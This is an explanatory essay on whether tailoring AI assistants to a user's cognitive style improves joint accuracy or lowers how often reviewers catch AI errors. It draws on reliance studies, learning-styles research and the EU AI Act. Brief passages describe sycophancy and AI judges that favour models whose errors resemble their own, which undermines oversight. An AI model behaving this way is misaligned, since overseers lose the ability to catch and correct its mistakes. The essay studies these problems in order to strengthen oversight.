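# Does tailoring AI assistants to how a person thinks help or weaken human oversight?

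## What tailoring changes and how oversight is measured

When an AI assistant is tailored, the form, manner, amount or timing of its help depends on something about the individual user. Designers tailor assistants to make them easier to work with, and often to help the person and the AI reach better decisions together. Human oversight means that a person examines an AI's outputs or actions and has the power to reject or correct them, and that person is often the user. Tailoring can therefore affect both how well the user and the AI perform together and how reliably the user notices the AI's mistakes, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

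In an invented example, a reviewer at a robotics company reads task plans for a household robot and rules each one safe or unsafe before the robot runs it. An AI assistant shows her its own verdict on every plan. The standard version gives all reviewers the same page of written reasoning. She finds the pages tiring, skims some, argues with others, and sometimes overrules a correct verdict. Because she has said she prefers pictures to text, the company then gives her a tailored version that draws each plan as a flow chart and adds one friendly line of explanation. She now follows the reasoning without effort and seldom overrules a correct verdict. She gets more plans right in total, but she also lets more of the assistant's mistakes through.

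### Three choices inside "tailoring"

Anyone who tailors an assistant has to decide what to measure about the user, what to change in the assistant, and what result to aim for. Two tailored assistants can differ on all three, so a finding about one may be weak evidence about the other.

The robotics company measured cognitive style, which *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* describes as stable attitudes, preferences or habitual strategies that shape how someone perceives, remembers, thinks and solves problems. Most research looks at whether people prefer pictures or words, and at whether they take in a situation as a whole (holistic) or work through its parts (analytic). Style is meant to be separate from ability. More ability is better on almost any task, but according to *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing*, no style is better in general and different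 styles suit different tasks.

Tailoring by style makes sense only if there is a crossover interaction, where people who prefer pictures do best with diagrams and people who prefer words do best with text. If both groups do best with diagrams, the designer should give everyone diagrams. *Individual Differences in Cognitive Constructs* also warns that style may be difficult to separate from ability in practice, so a designer who sorts users by style may partly be sorting them by skill. *Machine learning-driven model construction for automated classification of cognitive styles* attempts to automate the sorting for verbal and visual styles, but automation does not remove that difficulty.

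Need for cognition is a personality trait: how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire whose history Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018) recount in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*. Its creators wrote 45 items and kept the 34 that told university faculty apart from assembly line workers. A later version has 18 items, and Coelho and his co-authors cut it to six. Respondents rate how characteristic each statement is of them, on five points in some studies and nine in others. *Need for affect, need for cognition, and the desire for independence* gives two of the statements:

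- "I would prefer complex to simple problems"
- "I really enjoy a task that involves coming up with new solutions to problems"

Other items are reverse-worded and describe avoiding situations that call for thinking in depth. Scores correlate positively with intelligence, so this trait is not independent of ability either. Actively open-minded thinking, also measured by questionnaire, is the willingness to consider evidence and opinions against one's own view.

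A designer can also measure what the user knows about the subject, or observe what she does, such as how long she looks at each item, how often she switches to the AI's answer, and how many known errors she accepted in the last session. An assistant that tracks knowledge and behaviour can adapt as they change, whereas a trait score from a one-time questionnaire cannot reflect temporary states such as tiredness.

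The robotics company changed the form of the assistant's help (a flow chart in place of prose) and its manner (a friendlier tone). It could instead have changed the amount, by showing evidence without a verdict, or the timing, by withholding the verdict until the reviewer had entered her own. Some assistants vary their help without tailoring it to anyone. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention adaptive explanations that bring up alternative answers when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, a rule that is the same for every user.

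The aim determines what a designer does with the measurement. Suppose the reviewer scores low on need for cognition. If the aim is her comfort, the obvious choice is to shorten the explanations. If the aim is that she catches errors, the designer may instead use cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept AI advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. If the aim is joint accuracy, the better design is the one that produces more correct verdicts in total. If the aim is that she learns, slower work now may be acceptable in exchange for better unaided judgement later. The same score can therefore justify opposite designs, and a study showing that users liked a design is evidence only about comfort.

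### Reliance is behaviour

Over-reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes. A rushed reviewer may accept a verdict from an assistant she does not much trust, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what she accepted.

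Counting how often people follow the AI is also not enough to measure oversight. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three. At that same rate of following, the final decisions are 100% correct if people overrule the AI only when it is wrong, and 33.3% correct if they overrule it only when it is right.

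There is a further complication, which is that people often accept an answer because they had already reached it themselves. For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the level of reliance only over cases of disagreement:

reliance = Pr(final choice is the AI's answer, given that the AI's answer differs from the human's)

To apply this to a single reviewer, an experimenter needs to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of reliance. In 20 of them, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Experimenters can then tell whether someone who missed an AI error would have missed it anyway or gave up a right answer because of the advice. One measure in the review,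 relative self-reliance, is how often people keep their answer when they start right and the AI is wrong. Another, relative AI reliance, is how often they switch when they start wrong and the AI is right.

Asking for the person's own answer first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so people in these experiments may catch more errors than they would with an ordinary product that shows its answer immediately.

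Studies also define over-reliance differently. Many experiments count any accepted error, but one formula that Raees and Papangelis list counts only the cases where a person changed a right initial answer to a wrong one, as a share of all cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Percentages from different studies are therefore often not comparable. The most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's sample, used in 16 of the 22 experiments, was the accuracy of the final decision. This measure does not show whether people relied on the AI in the right cases.

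### Joint accuracy and the catch rate

Two numbers do most of the work in what follows. Joint accuracy is the share of all items on which the person, with the AI's help, ends up right. The catch rate is the share of cases in which the person judges correctly when the AI is wrong. In the notation of Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, q₁ is the person's accuracy when the AI is right and q₀ is the catch rate. With *a* for the AI's own accuracy,

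joint accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

The term a·q₁ is the share of items where the AI is right and the person accepts its answer. The term (1 − a)·q₀ is the share where the AI is wrong and the person corrects it. On yes-or-no items, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, the over-reliance rate is 1 − q₀ and the under-reliance rate is 1 − q₁.

Suppose the assistant judges 80 out of 100 robot plans correctly, and the reviewer works through all 100 with each version of the assistant.

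| | Standard assistant | Tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts she accepts (of 80) | 68 | 78 |
| Wrong verdicts she rejects (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Accuracy when the AI is right, q₁ | 85% | 97.5% |
| Catch rate, q₀ | 60% | 30% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 84% |

Joint accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.80 with the standard assistant and 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.84 with the tailored one. Tailoring raises accuracy by four percentage points but halves the catch rate, from 60% to 30%.

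The AI working alone would get 80 plans right. With the standard version, the reviewer corrects 12 errors but overturns 12 correct verdicts, so the net gain is zero. With the tailored version, she corrects 6 and overturns 2, a net gain of 4. If she would score below 84% unaided, she and the tailored AI achieve complementarity, meaning they do better together than either does alone. But the number of AI errors she misses rises from 8 to 14.

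Whether the tailored version is better depends on how harmful a missed AI error is compared with a needlessly overruled verdict. If a needless overruling counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed error as *k* units, the standard version's total is 12 + 8*k* and the tailored version's is 2 + 14*k*, so the tailored version does less harm only while *k* is below about 1.7. That may well be the case for many office tasks. It probably isn't for the robot if most of the assistant's errors are unsafe plans that it passed as safe, while most needless overrulings only delay a safe plan.

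### Why a more accurate AI makes the loss harder to see

When an assistant changes, joint accuracy changes by *a* times the change in q₁ plus (1 − *a*) times the change in the catch rate, q₀. The catch rate therefore matters less to joint accuracy as the AI improves. At 80% AI accuracy, a 30-point fall in the catch rate lowers joint accuracy by 6 points. At 99%, the same fall lowers it by only 0.3 points, and a rise of about 0.3 points in q₁ would cancel the loss.

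The next table uses the same reviewer behaviour as the example (q₁ of 85% and 97.5%, catch rates of 60% and 30%) and varies only the AI.

| AI accuracy | Joint accuracy, standard | Joint accuracy, tailored | Items needed to meet 20 AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.0% | 70.5% | 50 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 100 |
| 90% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 200 |
| 99% | 84.8% | 96.8% | 2,000 |

The tailored version looks better as the AI improves, even though the reviewer catches half as many errors with it in every row of the table. The two versions produce the same total number of wrong verdicts when the AI is about 71% accurate. If the tailored version wins a test on familiar plans but is then used on less familiar ones, and the AI's accuracy falls below 71%, it produces more wrong verdicts in total than the other version.

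The last column is a practical obstacle because a catch rate can only be measured on cases where the AI is wrong, and a good AI is rarely wrong. Even the 20 errors in the example are weak evidence. If the reviewer sees 20 different errors with each version, the standard error of the difference between her two catch rates is about 15 points, so a fall from 60% to 30% is only two standard errors. Experimenters can get more errors by adding probe questions, which have known answers and which the AI deliberately gets wrong. The result is then reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones.

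All of this assumes that each output is either right or wrong. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's answer can be partly correct, or can concern a question with no agreed answer. A reviewer might also find only one of two errors in a long answer, so experimenters have to decide in advance how to score partial detection.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any situation.

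The article sets no minimum catch rate, so a reviewer can know about automation bias and still catch only 6 of 20 errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Tailoring is a design decision, so this gap applies to it.

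These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amending law postponed the deadlines, partly because the technical standards were late.

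## Why a matched assistant could help or hurt checking

In the hypothetical example, the robot-plan reviewer caught fewer errors once the assistant drew flow charts for her. But a matched assistant could reasonably have the opposite effect, since someone who can follow an explanation easily should also find it easier to spot its mistakes. It could also hurt checking, because people mistake ease of reading for truth and an assistant that reasons like its user will share the user's blind spots.

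### Checking as a choice about effort

The argument that tailoring helps draws on *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which treats over-reliance as a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. A person who sees an AI's answer can accept it, verify it or solve the task alone. People weigh the effort of verifying or solving against what they stand to gain from being right, though not necessarily consciously.

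The simplest version of this choice is an inequality. A user checks when

perceived chance of error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking

Suppose that a missed error does the reviewer 10 units of harm and the effort of a check is equivalent to 1 unit. She checks whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. If a flow chart reduces the effort to 0.6 units, her threshold falls to 6%, and she checks some plans that she would previously have let through. These thresholds assume that a check always finds the error. If her checks find only half of the errors, the thresholds double to 20% and 12%. A well-fitting format could therefore help in two ways, by making checks easier and by making them more likely to find errors.

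Vasconcelos and colleagues use this account to explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In one of those experiments, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories from scratch, so the explanation did not make the AI's estimate easier to verify.

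Their own experiments used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw its proposed path, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which are laborious to solve alone, it reduced over-reliance.
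- Written directions contained the same path but took more work to follow. People over-relied more with them than with highlights, and no less than with the bare answer.
- Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.
- When the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.

This is good evidence that the form of an explanation can change the catch rate while its content stays the same. It is weaker evidence for tailoring. The highlighted path was easier for people in general, so the study alone supports giving everyone highlights. The case for tailoring also requires that different users find different formats easy to check. The one personal trait in the study, need for cognition, did not have the predicted effect in the hardest mazes. In an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes,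 explanations made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition.

### When perceived risk falls faster than effort

A tailored format may make checking easier and still lead a reviewer to stop checking, because it can also lower her estimate of how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose she thought that 15% of the standard version's verdicts were wrong. Her expected loss from not checking was 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit of effort a check took, so she checked. The tailored version reduces that effort to 0.6 units, but its clear charts and friendly tone also lower her estimate of the error rate to 5%. Her expected loss is now 0.5 units, less than the effort of a check, so she stops checking.

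If her estimate had fallen only to 8%, she would have kept checking. Checking less might be sensible if the assistant had become more accurate, but in the example it is still wrong on 20% of plans, so even her original estimate was too low.

The maze experiments cannot show which of the two effects would be stronger, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They always called the system "the AI", described its answers as suggestions, gave no accuracy figures, and withheld feedback during the main task. They also used explanations they call "perfect", in which every wrong answer came with a visible illegal move. A fluent paragraph about a robot plan may be wrong without any such visible mistake.

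A fair test of the cost-benefit case for tailoring would measure the time or effort each check takes, the user's estimate of the AI's error rate, and the catch rate. If a matched format made checking easier and left the estimated error rate unchanged but did not raise the catch rate, that would count strongly against the case. If the catch rate fell along with the estimated error rate, the cost-benefit reasoning could still hold, but tailoring would have hurt oversight.

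### Ease of reading and false confidence

One reason a more comfortable format might lower a user's estimate of the error rate is processing fluency, the psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. People tend to treat fluency as a sign of truth. Learners make a related mistake when they judge how much they have learned by how smoothly a lesson went. If the same happens with AI explanations, a format that suits its user will make both right and wrong answers more convincing.

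The closest large experiment varied the length of explanations. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people each estimate the probability that a language model had correctly answered 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions. In the part that tested length, 179 people saw long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words), or only about nine words giving the answer and how sure the model was.

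Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it did not. But people did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the evidence moderately favoured no difference. The models' internal confidence scores were much higher on the same measure, at about 0.75 to 0.78.

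So a change of presentation can raise people's confidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the argument about harm depends on this. But the experiment does not establish that ease of reading was responsible. Longer explanations take more effort to read, and people may have taken length as a sign of expertise. Applied directly to the robotics company, the result might even suggest that replacing pages of prose with a compact chart would lower the reviewer's confidence. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the answers independently, so longer explanations might sway expert reviewers less.

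A newer and much smaller experiment complicates the picture of length further. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 pieces of AI reasoning, seven of which had a planted error in the conclusion. Their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Length of AI response | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (catch rate) | Accuracy when the AI was right |
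|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The intervals for the catch rate overlap, and each of the three lengths had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so the errors at the medium length may just have been easier to spot. At most, the study gives reason to doubt that shorter is always safer.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not depend on the user's traits. They had the models write explanations with three levels of expressed certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure"), then analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve,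 presumably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. A reviewer who only has to pass or reject a plan would not need to find the right answer.

The fluency argument would fail if presenting the same content in a better-fitting format raised users' confidence in right answers but not in wrong ones. The share of errors users catch would then not fall, even as the assistant became more pleasant to use.

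### An assistant with the user's blind spots

The other argument about harm is that a second opinion protects against a mistake only if the second adviser does not make the same mistake. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this for breast-cancer screening, where a computer tool marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the tool and the reader miss features independently, the probability that both miss a feature is the product of their separate miss rates. If they tend to miss the same features, the probability exceeds that product by the covariance between their misses.

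For judgements that are simply right or wrong, one can write the covariance in terms of a correlation:

P(both wrong) = e_h·e_a + ρ·√(e_h(1 − e_h)·e_a(1 − e_a))

Here e_h is the person's error rate when working alone, e_a is the AI's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the person checks the AI's answers using the same judgement they would reach alone, the catch rate is 1 − P(both wrong)/e_a.

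If a person is wrong on 30% of items, an AI is wrong on 20%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of items, and the person catches 70% of the AI's errors. With a correlation of 0.4, the formula adds 0.4 × √(0.21 × 0.16), or about 7.3 percentage points, so both are wrong on about 13% of items and the person catches about 33% of the AI's errors.

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Both wrong | Catch rate | Person and AI agree (yes-or-no items) |
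|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2% | 88% | 55% |
| 0 | 6% | 70% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 52% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 13% | 33% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 15% | 84% |

Only the overlap between the person's errors and the AI's errors changes from row to row, while the accuracy of each stays the same. As the overlap grows, the two agree more often, so the assistant that gives the least protection also most often confirms what the user already thinks.

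A person's errors and an assistant's errors are probably somewhat correlated even without tailoring. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts that software reliability researchers had hoped separately written programs would fail on different inputs. But when 27 such programs were tested in an experiment, they often failed on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The argument against tailoring therefore depends on tailoring increasing this correlation.

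That premise is implausible if tailoring changes only the form of an answer, since a wrong verdict presented as a flow chart is still wrong. It becomes plausible when tailoring changes how the assistant reaches its answers or which evidence it shows. An assistant that judged each robot plan as a whole, to suit a reviewer who does the same, might miss the same single dangerous step that she misses. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, would have a similar effect, since the assistant would repeat the user's errors back to her.

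Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested the effects of such an overlap in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*. They first had 305 people estimate ages from photographs, predict whether defendants would reoffend, or predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again. The researchers used the results to build equally accurate decision aids. "Human-like" aids erred where most people err, and "anti-human-like" aids erred where most people are right. Another 596 people answered each question, saw an aid's advice, and could then change their answer.

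People rated the human-like aids as more accurate, more useful and more predictable than the anti-human-like ones, although the accuracy was identical. When an aid contradicted them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% of the time if it was anti-human-like. The regression coefficients allow a rough split by the quality of the advice:

| Advice that contradicted the person | Share accepted, human-like aid | Share accepted, anti-human-like aid |
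|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 36% |
| Wrong | 34% | 12% |

Similarity therefore makes people worse at catching an aid's errors in two ways. They are more likely to have made the same mistake already, and those who started with the right answer are more likely to give it up. However, the anti-human-like aids made their mistakes on easy questions, where people had good reason to keep their own answers. Accordingly, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found no evidence that similarity changes people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Their aids also imitated the errors of people in general, not those of the individual user, so the experiment shows what matched errors would do but not that tailoring produces them.

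In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that nine AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. This is only an analogy for human reviewers, but the mechanism is the same, since a judge is less likely to notice an error that it would have made itself.

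To help settle the matter for a given pair, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the other party's own errors by the checker's miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example with a correlation of 0.4, the person misses 67% of the AI's own errors but only 30% of independent ones, a ratio of about 2.2. If tailoring an assistant's reasoning left this ratio unchanged, the blind-spot argument would fail for that assistant. The same gap distorts tests that use probe questions. Probes written by someone else would put this person's catch rate at 70%, but the person catches only 33% of the assistant's real errors.

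### The case for deliberate mismatch

If shared errors weaken oversight, a designer might choose an assistant that reasons differently from its user. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) make a similar point about expert systems, warning that designing them to mimic human experts "may be misguided". They say correlated errors usually reduce accuracy only slightly. However, their example compares a user who is right 40% of the time after rejecting advice with one who is right 60% of the time. If both users are right 60% of the time, their formula gives a fall in accuracy from 74% to 67%.

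Strigini and colleagues ask when it would be worth giving up some of the machine's accuracy to gain diversity. The error formula shows that this trade can reduce the share of items that both the person and the AI get wrong. That share is 7.5% with an AI that is wrong on 25% of items and whose errors are unrelated to the person's. It is 13% with the more accurate AI, whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the person's.

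The price is more disagreement. On yes-or-no items, the person and the less accurate AI would disagree on 40 items in every 100, compared with about 23 for the correlated pair. Someone has to settle each of those disputes, and the whole benefit depends on settling them well. Consider the 20%-error AI again, with the same person:

| How the person settles disagreements | Joint accuracy, ρ = 0 | Joint accuracy, ρ = 0.4 |
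|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 94% | 87% |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 86% | 82% |
| By coin toss | 75% | 75% |

An assistant with different blind spots doesn't improve joint accuracy if the reviewer cannot tell who is right. Lehner and colleagues show that indiscriminate caution can even lower accuracy. In their example, the aid is right 70% of the time and a user who ignores it is right 60% of the time. A user who rejects its advice has less time left, so she is right only 40% of the time. If she accepts half of the advice at random, her overall accuracy is 55%, lower than the 60% she would get by ignoring the aid entirely.

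Another risk is disuse, where people neglect an aid that would have helped them. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people turned down more good advice from the dissimilar aids and thought less of them. Participants had to look at the advice, but an ordinary user could close the program. Overall accuracy was still slightly higher with the dissimilar aids, though the difference was only borderline significant, because these aids disagreed with people more often and so had more chances to correct them.

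None of this supports an awkward format. If a poorly fitting layout raised the effort of a check from 1 to 1.6, the reviewer who puts the error rate at 15% would stop checking, unless the awkwardness also made her more suspicious. An easy format with reasoning that visibly differs from the user's is more promising. Koch (2026) proposes a testable version of this idea in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. Explanations that mainly add fluency should raise people's confidence more than they improve its accuracy, while explanations that expose discrepancies between the user's reasoning and the model's should help people judge when to rely on the model.

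The order of work also matters because, as both Strigini and colleagues and Ghanem point out, a person who sees the machine's output first may no longer be an independent check. A reviewer who records her own verdict first preserves whatever differences exist between her judgment and the machine's, but she has to do the task herself every time. Those differences can be useful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, attribute part of the gain from combining human and AI fact-checks to errors that only partly overlapped.

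An experiment could separate these arguments by independently varying how well the format fits the person and how similarly the assistant reasons, but none of the experiments above varied both. If this section's argument is right, people should catch the largest share of errors when the format fits them and the assistant reasons differently from them. If a fitting format lowers that share however the assistant reasons, false confidence is the bigger problem.

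## Teaching experiments that match instruction to the learner

For more than half a century, educational psychologists have sorted students by ability, personality or style, taught them in different ways and compared their test scores. Lessons matched to a student's style have seldom produced better scores than a good lesson given to everyone. Lessons matched to what the student already knows have a better record, but learning more from a correct lesson is a different skill from noticing when a lesson is wrong.

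### Cronbach and Snow's search for interactions

In the 1950s, experimental psychologists compared treatments and regarded differences between people as noise. Other psychologists measured those differences and paid little attention to treatments. Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, called for researchers to combine the two approaches. In education, this meant looking for aptitude-treatment interactions, where the effect of a teaching method (the "treatment") depends on a trait of the learner. Any such trait counts as an "aptitude", including personality and prior knowledge.

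If schools knew which students learn most from which teaching method, they could give each student the right one. To find out, Lee Cronbach and his colleague Richard Snow reanalysed many published studies. In their 1977 handbook, they considered it established that interactions between student and method exist, and some had replicated. But researchers understood few of them, and none was ready for teachers to use.

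Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, report that Cronbach and Snow blamed short treatments and weak methods. Later researchers ran longer studies in real classrooms. Many of them tested the idea that less able students learn more from structured lessons with explicit guidance, while more able students learn more when they have some freedom. The results still conflicted:

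| Students and subject | More structured or less structured lessons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 180 sixth-graders, reading | Fixed sequence of skills, or frequent discussion | As predicted, but only in scores projected from a regression |
| Fourth-graders, fractions | Teacher-led examples, or work at the student's own pace | As predicted, on the harder problems |
| 117 grade-school students, fractions | Individual assignments, or group work with some choice | No interaction with ability |
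| Fifth- and sixth-graders, letter puzzles | Set workbook exercises, or free choice of exercises | No interaction with ability |
| 146 ninth-graders, social studies | Lectures, or students' own inquiry and discussion | The reverse on multiple-choice questions, nothing on essays |

One reason for the conflict is that "structure" meant something different in each study. In the social studies experiment, the researchers suggested afterwards that lectures are demanding because students have to follow, take notes and memorise at once. That is plausible, but it means the label "structured" did not predict which students a lesson would suit. The studies also used different ability tests and final tests. Designers of AI assistants face the same problem with a finding such as "simple explanations help novices", since two explanations can be simple in unrelated ways.

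Small samples are another reason. Suppose an experimenter divides 60 students by trait and by method into four groups of 15. The standard error of the method's average effect is about 0.26 standard deviations. The interaction, which is the difference between the method's effects on the two kinds of student, has a standard error twice as large, about 0.52. If the true interaction were half a standard deviation, such an experiment would detect it only about one time in six.

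Studies of locus of control, a personality trait, have produced similar results. People with an internal locus of control believe that their successes and failures result from their own actions, while people with an external locus attribute them to other causes. Pashler and his co-authors describe three experiments in mathematics classes for future teachers. In one, students with an internal locus did better with less guidance and students with an external locus did better with more, but only on the immediate test. The other two found no significant interaction between locus of control and guidance. The experimenters suggested that they might have found none because the lessons were short or because the samples had just under 60 students. Pashler and his co-authors call the overall evidence for this interaction "modest".

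How well a type of instruction suits a learner can also depend on conditions such as the teacher, the subject or the decade. By 1975, Cronbach himself was warning that "generalizations decay".

### What a matching experiment has to show

Learning styles became far more popular in schools than Cronbach and Snow's work. The usual claim is that a "visual learner" should get pictures and a "verbal learner" should get words. Pashler and colleagues set out what an experiment must do to support it:

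- divide learners into groups by style
- assign learners within each group at random to different teaching methods
- give everyone the same test
- find that the method that works best for one group differs from the method that works best for another

The last condition is the crossover interaction. The invented scores below show why a weaker result will not do. Half of the students prefer pictures, half prefer text, and both halves learn best from pictures:

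| | Picture lesson | Text lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Students who prefer pictures | 80 | 60 |
| Students who prefer text | 70 | 65 |

Style makes a difference here, because pictures are worth 20 points to one group and only 5 to the other. Students with matched lessons also average more than students with mismatched ones, 72.5 against 65. Yet a teacher who gave everyone pictures would get an average of 75, so matching is pointless. In the next table the groups cross over:

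| | Picture lesson | Text lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Students who prefer pictures | 80 | 60 |
| Students who prefer text | 65 | 75 |

Matching now gives an average of 77.5, while pictures for everyone would give 72.5.

The general rule for two groups of equal size is short. Let *m* be the average advantage of matched over mismatched lessons, and *f* the average advantage of the better format over the other one. Then

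gain from matching, compared with the better format for everyone = (*m* − *f*)/2

Matching loses 2.5 points in the first table, where *m* is 7.5 and *f* is 12.5, and gains 5 points in the second, where *m* is 15 and *f* is 5. Matching helps only when fitting the person matters more than the general quality of the format.

Pashler and colleagues concede one exception in a footnote. If an aid helps one group and does nothing for the other, sorting people may still be worthwhile, for example to avoid spending money or time on those who would not benefit.

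Pashler and his co-authors searched a very large literature and found only one education study that might meet the conditions. Its researchers sorted gifted high-school students by whether their analytical, creative or practical ability was strongest, and students whose psychology course matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But the researchers classified only 112 of 324 students, dropped outliers without explaining why, and did not report the raw scores. Pashler's team also mentions one apparent crossover in a study that trained people to use software.

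Massa and Mayer's experiments, published in 2006, had a stronger design and more closely resembled getting help from an AI assistant. Students took a computer-based electronics lesson with help screens that added either text or diagrams. Massa and Mayer sorted the students using nearly 20 measures of preference and ability, and found no tendency for students to do better when the help matched their preference. A trial with 123 medical residents varied whether a problem came before or after the information needed to solve it. It also found no benefit from matching the order to the learner.

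### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Later syntheses seem to contradict one another. The most favourable one pooled 21 experiments, most of them comparing text, pictures and audio, with 1,712 participants in total. Participants did better with matched than with mismatched instruction, by g = 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). Both g and the similar measure d express differences in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.31 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

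Peterson and Meissel's 2015 meta-analysis covered 15 studies that used Riding's Cognitive Style Analysis, a test that places people on one scale from verbal to imagery and another from "wholistic" to analytic. *Learning styles*, ACU's guide for university teachers, reports average effects close to zero. In 2025, John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary reviewed 17 earlier meta-analyses and found an effect of d = 0.04 for matching instruction to the learner, according to Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025).

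**An average benefit from matching does not show that both style groups benefited.** In the 21 experiments, both groups did better with their matched format, a pattern called a crossover, on only 11 of 42 outcome measures (26%), even counting any positive difference, however small. If matching had no effect and neither format were better, each group would do better with its matched format half the time by chance, so both would do so on about 25% of measures. Chance would produce fewer crossovers where one format was better for everyone, so some of the 11 may be real, but the count is weak evidence for matching.

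A 2018 experiment by Rassaei shows how an average can favour matching even when one format is better for everyone. Sixty-two learners of English read passages in which definitions of new words appeared as text or played as audio. Students classed as auditory learners did better with audio by 1.9 to 2.6 standard deviations, and those classed as visual learners also did better with audio, by 1.2 to 1.5. Subtracting mismatched from matched results in each group and averaging the two differences gives an advantage of about 0.4 standard deviations for matching, although audio was better for both groups.

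A teacher would also gain less than 0.31 from matching, because about half of the students get their match anyway when everyone is taught in the same format. If neither format is better overall, matching adds only about 0.16. If one format is better by more than 0.31, giving everyone that format works better than matching. Differences that large do occur. In another meta-analysis, students who heard an explanation while looking at pictures outperformed students who read the same words beside the pictures by g = 0.70.

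**Many studies did not test matching.** Hattie and O'Leary separated experiments on matching from studies that only correlate style scores with achievement. The correlational studies averaged r = 0.24. Whitfield, in *From Categories to Clarity*, notes that this explains less than 6% of the differences in performance. But a correlation of that size is equivalent to a d of about 0.5 on the scale used for experiments, more than ten times the effect of matching. A synthesis that mixes the two kinds of study could therefore make style look quite important.

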